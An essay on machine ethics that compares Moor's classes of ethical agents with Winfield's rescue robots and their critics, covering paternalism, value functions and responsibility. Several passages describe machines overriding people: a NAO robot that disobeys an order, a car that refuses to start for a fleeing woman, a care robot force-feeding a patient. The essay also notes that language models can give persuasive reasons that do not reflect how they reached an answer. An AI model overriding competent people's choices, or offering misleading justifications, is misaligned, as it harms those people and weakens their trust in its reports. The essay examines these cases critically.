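In 2006, the philosopher James Moor divided ethical agents into four classes. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) explains them.

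| Class | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | Its actions help or harm people, whether or not anyone intended this | A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built in ethical precautions, usually for safety or security | A cash machine that has to pay out the right amount |
| Explicit ethical agent | It processes ethical information about a variety of situations and resolves conflicts between principles | The robots in Asimov's stories |
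| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, meaning thoughts that are about something | A normal adult human |

Winfield classified his rescuer robot as an explicit ethical agent. It simulates the results of its actions and uses ethical rules to choose between them, which he counts as reasoning about ethics. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* also includes the Bristol robots in its survey, which is limited to explicit agents. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, thought the rescuer might be closer to a cash machine, because it handled only one kind of situation and couldn't justify what it did.

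Winfield disagrees with Dennis and Fisher partly because they expect different things of an explicit agent. Winfield mentions the ability to justify a moral judgement only when he describes full agents, whereas Dennis and Fisher, in their survey, require it of explicit agents too. Moor's text supports both readings. He mentions justification when he describes full agents, but he also says the best way to test an explicit agent would be to ask it for its reasons.

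Sharkey seems to be nearer the truth about the 2014 e-puck. The robot's simulation worked out new facts, such as where a proxy would be in 10 seconds, but its ethics consisted of fixed weights for one kind of danger. The comparison with a cash machine is still a little unfair, because nobody had told the robot which action would protect the proxy. The 2019 NAO comes closer to being an explicit agent, because it ranked separate rules about safety and obedience and logged how it applied them. Moor says the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree.

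Moor thought computers' lack of common sense was probably the most serious objection to ethical robots. The vision-language models that Google tested in 2025 partly address this objection, because they cover a much wider range of situations than any Bristol robot and can give reasons for their answers. But they also make Moor's test less useful, since a model trained on huge amounts of human writing can produce a persuasive justification whether or not it describes how the model reached its answer. The NAO's log is harder to read, but it records the comparisons that produced the robot's choice.

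### Whose ethics the robot follows

Sharkey argues that the programmers have already made the ethical choice. The robot predicts which actions will lead to a fall, but a person decided beforehand that falls are bad and how much weight to give them. The program also produced the robot's apparent hesitation between two victims.

Predicting harm can't by itself amount to ethical decision-making, since a swindler has to predict harm too. The shell game supports this conclusion, because the helpful assistant and the aggressive one differed only in how they valued the same predictions. Whatever is ethical about the rescuing robot must therefore come from its value function, which people wrote.

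People get many of their values from others too, as the philosopher Erica Neely points out in Poulsen and colleagues by comparing programming a machine to raising a child. But an adult can reject what her parents taught her and a soldier can refuse an immoral order, while the rescue robot can't question its scores. Hew, whom Sharkey cites, goes further and says a machine can deserve moral praise only if its rules, and the mechanisms that supply them, don't come entirely from people outside it. Machine learning doesn't obviously meet this condition, because people write the learning program and choose the examples.

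Miller and colleagues apply a different test, under which a decision is ethical only if it is part of a process by which the agent develops ethical expertise. According to Sharkey, they require a machine to sense something of the outside world, measure how acceptable the current situation is, and reprogram itself to do better in future. The e-puck fails the last requirement because it kept no record of past decisions or their results. Its designers learned from its failures, so they developed some expertise, but the robot did not. The 2019 proof covers one fixed set of rules, so it would no longer apply if the robot met this requirement by rewriting them.

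Winfield replied to criticism of this kind with the example of a bystander who stops a child, absorbed in her phone, from walking into a hole in the pavement. The act keeps her safe, but most people would also call it good because it expresses care for someone else. Winfield says that the intention behind an act makes it ethical. Robots have no intentions, he says, but an ethical robot puts its designers' good intentions into practice.

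This reply locates the ethics in the designers, so much of Sharkey's point stands. It also applies equally to a lawn mower's guard, which carries out someone's good intentions without predicting anything, so it can't show that the rescuer belongs in a higher class than the lawn mower.

Sharkey would prefer to call the Bristol work safety research. She thinks that a situation calls for moral competence when the right answer is ambiguous and somebody has to interpret what is going on between people, whereas keeping a robot out of a hole only requires understanding the physical surroundings. Her view seems right for the rescue of one proxy, but less clearly right for the NAO that disobeyed an order so that it could prevent harm, because people can reasonably disagree about when a robot should disobey.

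The philosopher Fabio Fossa replies in the same collection that a safe action can still be unethical. He imagines a patient who is very weak but of sound mind and decides to stop eating. Her care robot keeps feeding her and arguably wrongs her, even though it doesn't injure her. The Bristol robots could make the same mistake because they measure only physical danger and obedience.

### Whether there is a good reason to build one

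Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject the usual reasons for giving machines moral reasoning. If the aim is to prevent injuries, they say, engineers already know how. Lawn mowers have guards, lift doors have sensors, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. A machine can also work in a morally serious setting without making the decisions. Their example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk that the caller is having a heart attack. A human operator then decides what to do.

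By this reasoning, the best response to a hole in the floor is a fence, which is cheap and doesn't depend on a forecast. But a fence helps only with hazards known in advance, not with a ball that has just rolled into someone's path. Even in that case, a robot could sound an alarm and let the person decide what to do, as the operator does with Corti.

Another common argument is that machines are becoming too complex for designers to foresee everything they will do. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, wrote that more sophisticated machines would need "ethical subroutines" of their own. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that engineers can restrict where such machines work. AlphaGo could make moves its designers didn't expect, but this endangered nobody because it only played Go. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also find it inconsistent to say both that robots need ethics because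 they are unpredictable and that ethics will make people trust them.

Winfield agrees with some of this. He doesn't think that robots with ethical rules are inevitable, and he doesn't accept complexity as a special justification for them. He also doubts that they would increase public trust, though he says nobody will know until someone runs field trials.

Winfield thinks building such robots can teach us something about ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that ethical theories have little to do with how people actually make moral judgements, so putting a theory into a machine won't explain human morality. They are probably right about human psychology, but programming a rule can still reveal gaps in the rule. Winfield's rescue rule seemed complete when one person was in danger, but it didn't specify how to combine the scores for two people.

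Sharkey accepts that this work is likely to improve our understanding of ethics. She is less convinced that anyone has to build a robot to discover its limits, which she says are usually easy to identify without testing. This is often true, but the dithering appeared only in trials.

Other writers think the reasons are stronger. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, warn that neglecting the ethical effects of what machines do could have serious repercussions. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, weigh both sides and conclude that there are strong reasons to continue developing artificial moral agents responsibly. Fossa argues that if we fully automate a job that requires moral judgement, we have to either ignore its moral side or design for it. This problem doesn't arise for Corti because a person still makes the decision, but it would if Corti dispatched ambulances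 by itself.

Fossa's condition seems right. An ethical layer is much easier to justify when nobody can remove the hazard beforehand and no person has time to decide, but danger alone doesn't justify one. Some rescues meet both conditions, though most of the jobs people now propose for robots don't.

In practice, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots said to have ethical reasoning, to protect the public while academics study the issues. Winfield called a plea to stop commercial development premature because none had begun. No such robots were in use even in 2025, so a moratorium would have hindered his research very little.

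### What a score of outcomes leaves out

A robot might be able to keep a woman away from a hole either by standing in her way or by telling her, falsely, that her daughter is calling from across the room. Either way, she ends up in the same place, equally safe. A consequence engine that scores only final positions would rate the two actions equally, but most people would think the lie needs further justification.

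Predicted positions don't show whether a person has consented to a risk. Two people may walk the same path towards the same hazard, one by accident and the other after considering the danger. Their predicted positions are identical, but a robot may have good reason to stop only the first.

Fairness is harder still, because it often can't be seen in a single decision. In the software version of the rescue experiment, the same person always fell, although none of the robot's choices looked unfair on its own. An engine that scores each choice separately and keeps no record can't detect this pattern. A running total like the one proposed in *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) might reveal it, if the total tracked who had benefited from each choice.

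Programmers can add some of these considerations to a machine. Dennis and Fisher's survey describes GenEth, a program by Susan and Michael Anderson that learns an ethical principle from the judgements of professional ethicists. It compares two actions on several ethical features, which in one version include honouring commitments, minimising harm and respecting autonomy. For example, if one action is much worse for a patient's privacy and the other is slightly worse for her safety, the learned principle might still rank the safer action higher. GenEth can then explain its choice by stating how the two actions compared.

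Another system in the survey, ETHAN, handles duties more directly. A planner for an unmanned aircraft labels each plan with the principles it would violate, such as a rule of the air or the duty not to collide with people. ETHAN then ranks the plans by which violations are worse in the circumstances, so it can treat breaking a rule as bad even when nobody gets hurt.

The Bristol robots don't consider duties because their value functions leave them out, and programmers could add some duties without giving up simulation. They would still need another way to get facts that simulation can't provide, such as whether someone has made a promise. In the case studies that Dennis and Fisher surveyed, researchers either used very simple methods to obtain such facts or supplied them in advance.

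### Stopping a competent adult

A robot that prevents harm to an adult who has chosen to take a risk may wrong her, even if it predicted the harm correctly. This is the usual objection to paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, points out that a robot that took Asimov's First Law seriously might interfere with many of our plans, because most plans involve some risk. He also distinguishes a robot's competence to decide from its right to decide. A robot might be able to choose a person's next meal, but she would probably prefer, with good reason, to choose it herself.

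Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the example of an elderly person who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Fetching it may be bad for the person's health, but refusing may be disrespectful. In another of their examples, a woman who has been drinking tries to escape from a violent partner by car. The car correctly identifies the danger of her driving after drinking and won't start, which leaves her in greater danger from her partner.

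Sometimes interference is clearly justified. Susan and Michael Anderson describe a robot that pushes a young child to the ground to stop him from running in front of a car. The injury is small, the danger is great, and the child can't judge the risk. An adult on her phone who is about to walk into a hole is an intermediate case, because she is able to decide for herself but hasn't chosen to fall in. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that if there is no time to warn a man about an unsafe bridge, someone may hold him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river.

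Mill's argument depends on the man not knowing about the danger. By default, the Bristol robots model the proxy as "irresponsibly unaware of danger", as Winfield puts it. That was true of a robot programmed to drive straight ahead, but it would often be false of real people, such as a repairman who probably knows about the hole he is walking towards.

An earlier program by the Andersons, which Sharkey describes, shows what a better rule might look like. The program used cases in medical ethics to learn when a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment. Under the rule it learned, the worker should do so only if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would cause either some harm or a serious loss of benefit. The worker should therefore accept a fully autonomous refusal, however bad the predicted outcome.

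A rescue robot often won't have time to find out how autonomous someone's choice is. Briefly blocking an adult who knows the danger is a small wrong, while letting her fall may do irreversible harm, so a first interruption is easy to defend. Continuing to block her after she has shown that she understands the danger is harder to defend. A robot that respects this difference would have to treat the same predicted fall differently before and after she answers, as Winfield's NAO did when the proxy replied to its warning.

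### The case for functional morality

The best defence of the Bristol robots relies on Wallach and Allen's distinction between two levels below full moral agency, and doesn't claim that the robots have moral minds. A machine has operational morality if any moral significance it has depends on its designers and users. It has functional morality if it can itself assess moral challenges and respond to them. Sharkey explains that, in their view, machines differ in how independently they act and how sensitive they are to morally relevant facts, with no sharp line between the levels.

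On this view, the rescuer robot has made a small start toward ethical decision-making. It shows some independence, because it leaves its own task to help somebody without being told to. Its sensitivity is very low, since the e-puck responded only to danger and the NAO only to danger and orders. Researchers can measure and improve both qualities without first settling whether a robot is conscious.

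Moor defends a similar approach by comparing ethics with chess. A chess program has neither consciousness nor free will, but it plays well because it receives the right information and processes it well. He sees no reason why ethical choices should be different. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that ethics isn't like chess, where everyone agrees on what counts as a win. Their reply is strong for hard dilemmas, but much weaker for rescuing one inattentive person from a hole, because almost everyone wants the same result.

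Researchers also disagree about whether a machine needs feelings to act ethically. Sharkey cites the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality to the way mammals care for their young and feel distress when they are in danger. A robot has nothing comparable. The Andersons answer that emotions often lead people to behave badly, so an ethical robot should recognise other people's feelings without having any of its own. Moor suggests giving robots a database of human needs and the behaviour that reveals them. The Bristol robots could not recognise feelings and had no such database, so the experiments can't show how ethically a machine without feelings could act.

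Winfield is convinced that ethical behaviour requires an agent to model itself and others and to predict the consequences of their actions. The strongest form of this argument is that no agent can prevent harm it can't foresee. Taken literally, this is false, because the guard on a lawn mower prevents injuries that only its designer foresaw.

Designers can't foresee harm that depends on where a person happens to be walking at a given moment, so the machine has to predict it. Prediction is therefore necessary for some kinds of help, but it isn't enough, because a machine that can predict harm won't necessarily act to prevent it.

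### Prediction, choice and responsibility

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether the robot predicts correctly, whether it chooses by a good rule, and who should answer for the result. A robot can predict correctly and choose by a terrible rule, or apply a good rule to a false prediction. Knowing how well it predicted and chose doesn't settle who is responsible.

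| Question | What evidence could bear on it | Example from the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Does the robot predict correctly? | Comparisons of its forecasts with what happens, including false alarms | The NAO of 2019 misjudged the walking times and met the proxy from the side |
| Does it choose by a defensible rule? | Moral argument, difficult test cases and the views of the people affected | The aggressive assistant in the shell game predicted well but made the player lose |
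| Who is responsible for the choice? | Records of who designed, approved and used the robot, and what they knew | The experimenters wrote the rules and set up every trial |

More accurate forecasts can't make a bad rule better. Even if the e-puck had predicted every path perfectly, its value function would still not have included promises or consent. A successful rescue doesn't prove that a rule is right either, because a robot that always obeyed its owner would pass any test in which the owner ordered a rescue. To evaluate the rule itself, researchers would have to vary the morally important features while keeping the physical outcome the same, for instance by comparing a person who knows about the hazard with one who doesn't.

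Moor accepts that robots can be causally responsible for harm, as a faulty brake is responsible for a crash, and that we could then repair or reprogram them. The Andersons think machines lack the qualities needed for moral responsibility, and want to blame a machine's bad behaviour on the people who designed and built it. Deborah Johnson, whose argument Sharkey adopts, compares computer systems to a landmine. The people who made and laid it are still responsible when it explodes long after they have gone. They would be responsible even if the device assessed its surroundings before exploding, because people would have written the rules for the assessment.

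John Sullins's criteria for moral agency are less demanding. According to Sharkey, he would call a robot a moral agent if it acts independently, seems to act deliberately, and behaves in a way that makes sense only if we assume it has a responsibility to someone. A robot that leaves its path to save another fails the last condition, because its predictions and scores completely explain the detour without assuming any responsibility. The psychologist Bertram Malle suggests a criterion that is easier to test, which is whether a robot can take blame into account in its later actions. The rescuing robot couldn't, because it had no way to receive blame and no memory of what it had done.

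Responsibility stays with people, often with several of them. Suppose a woman falls into a hole while a rescue robot stands nearby. If the robot's log shows that it predicted no fall, investigators should look at the simulator and the sensors. If it predicted the fall but gave more weight to finishing its delivery, the fault lies with whoever chose the weights. If its makers had warned that it couldn't detect holes, and it worked as they had described, the care home that relied on it may be to blame.

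Sharkey concludes that people should keep robots out of roles that need moral understanding, such as deciding when to restrict a child's activities. Winfield would not rule out such uses forever, but he would want a public consultation before anyone deployed an explicitly ethical robot.
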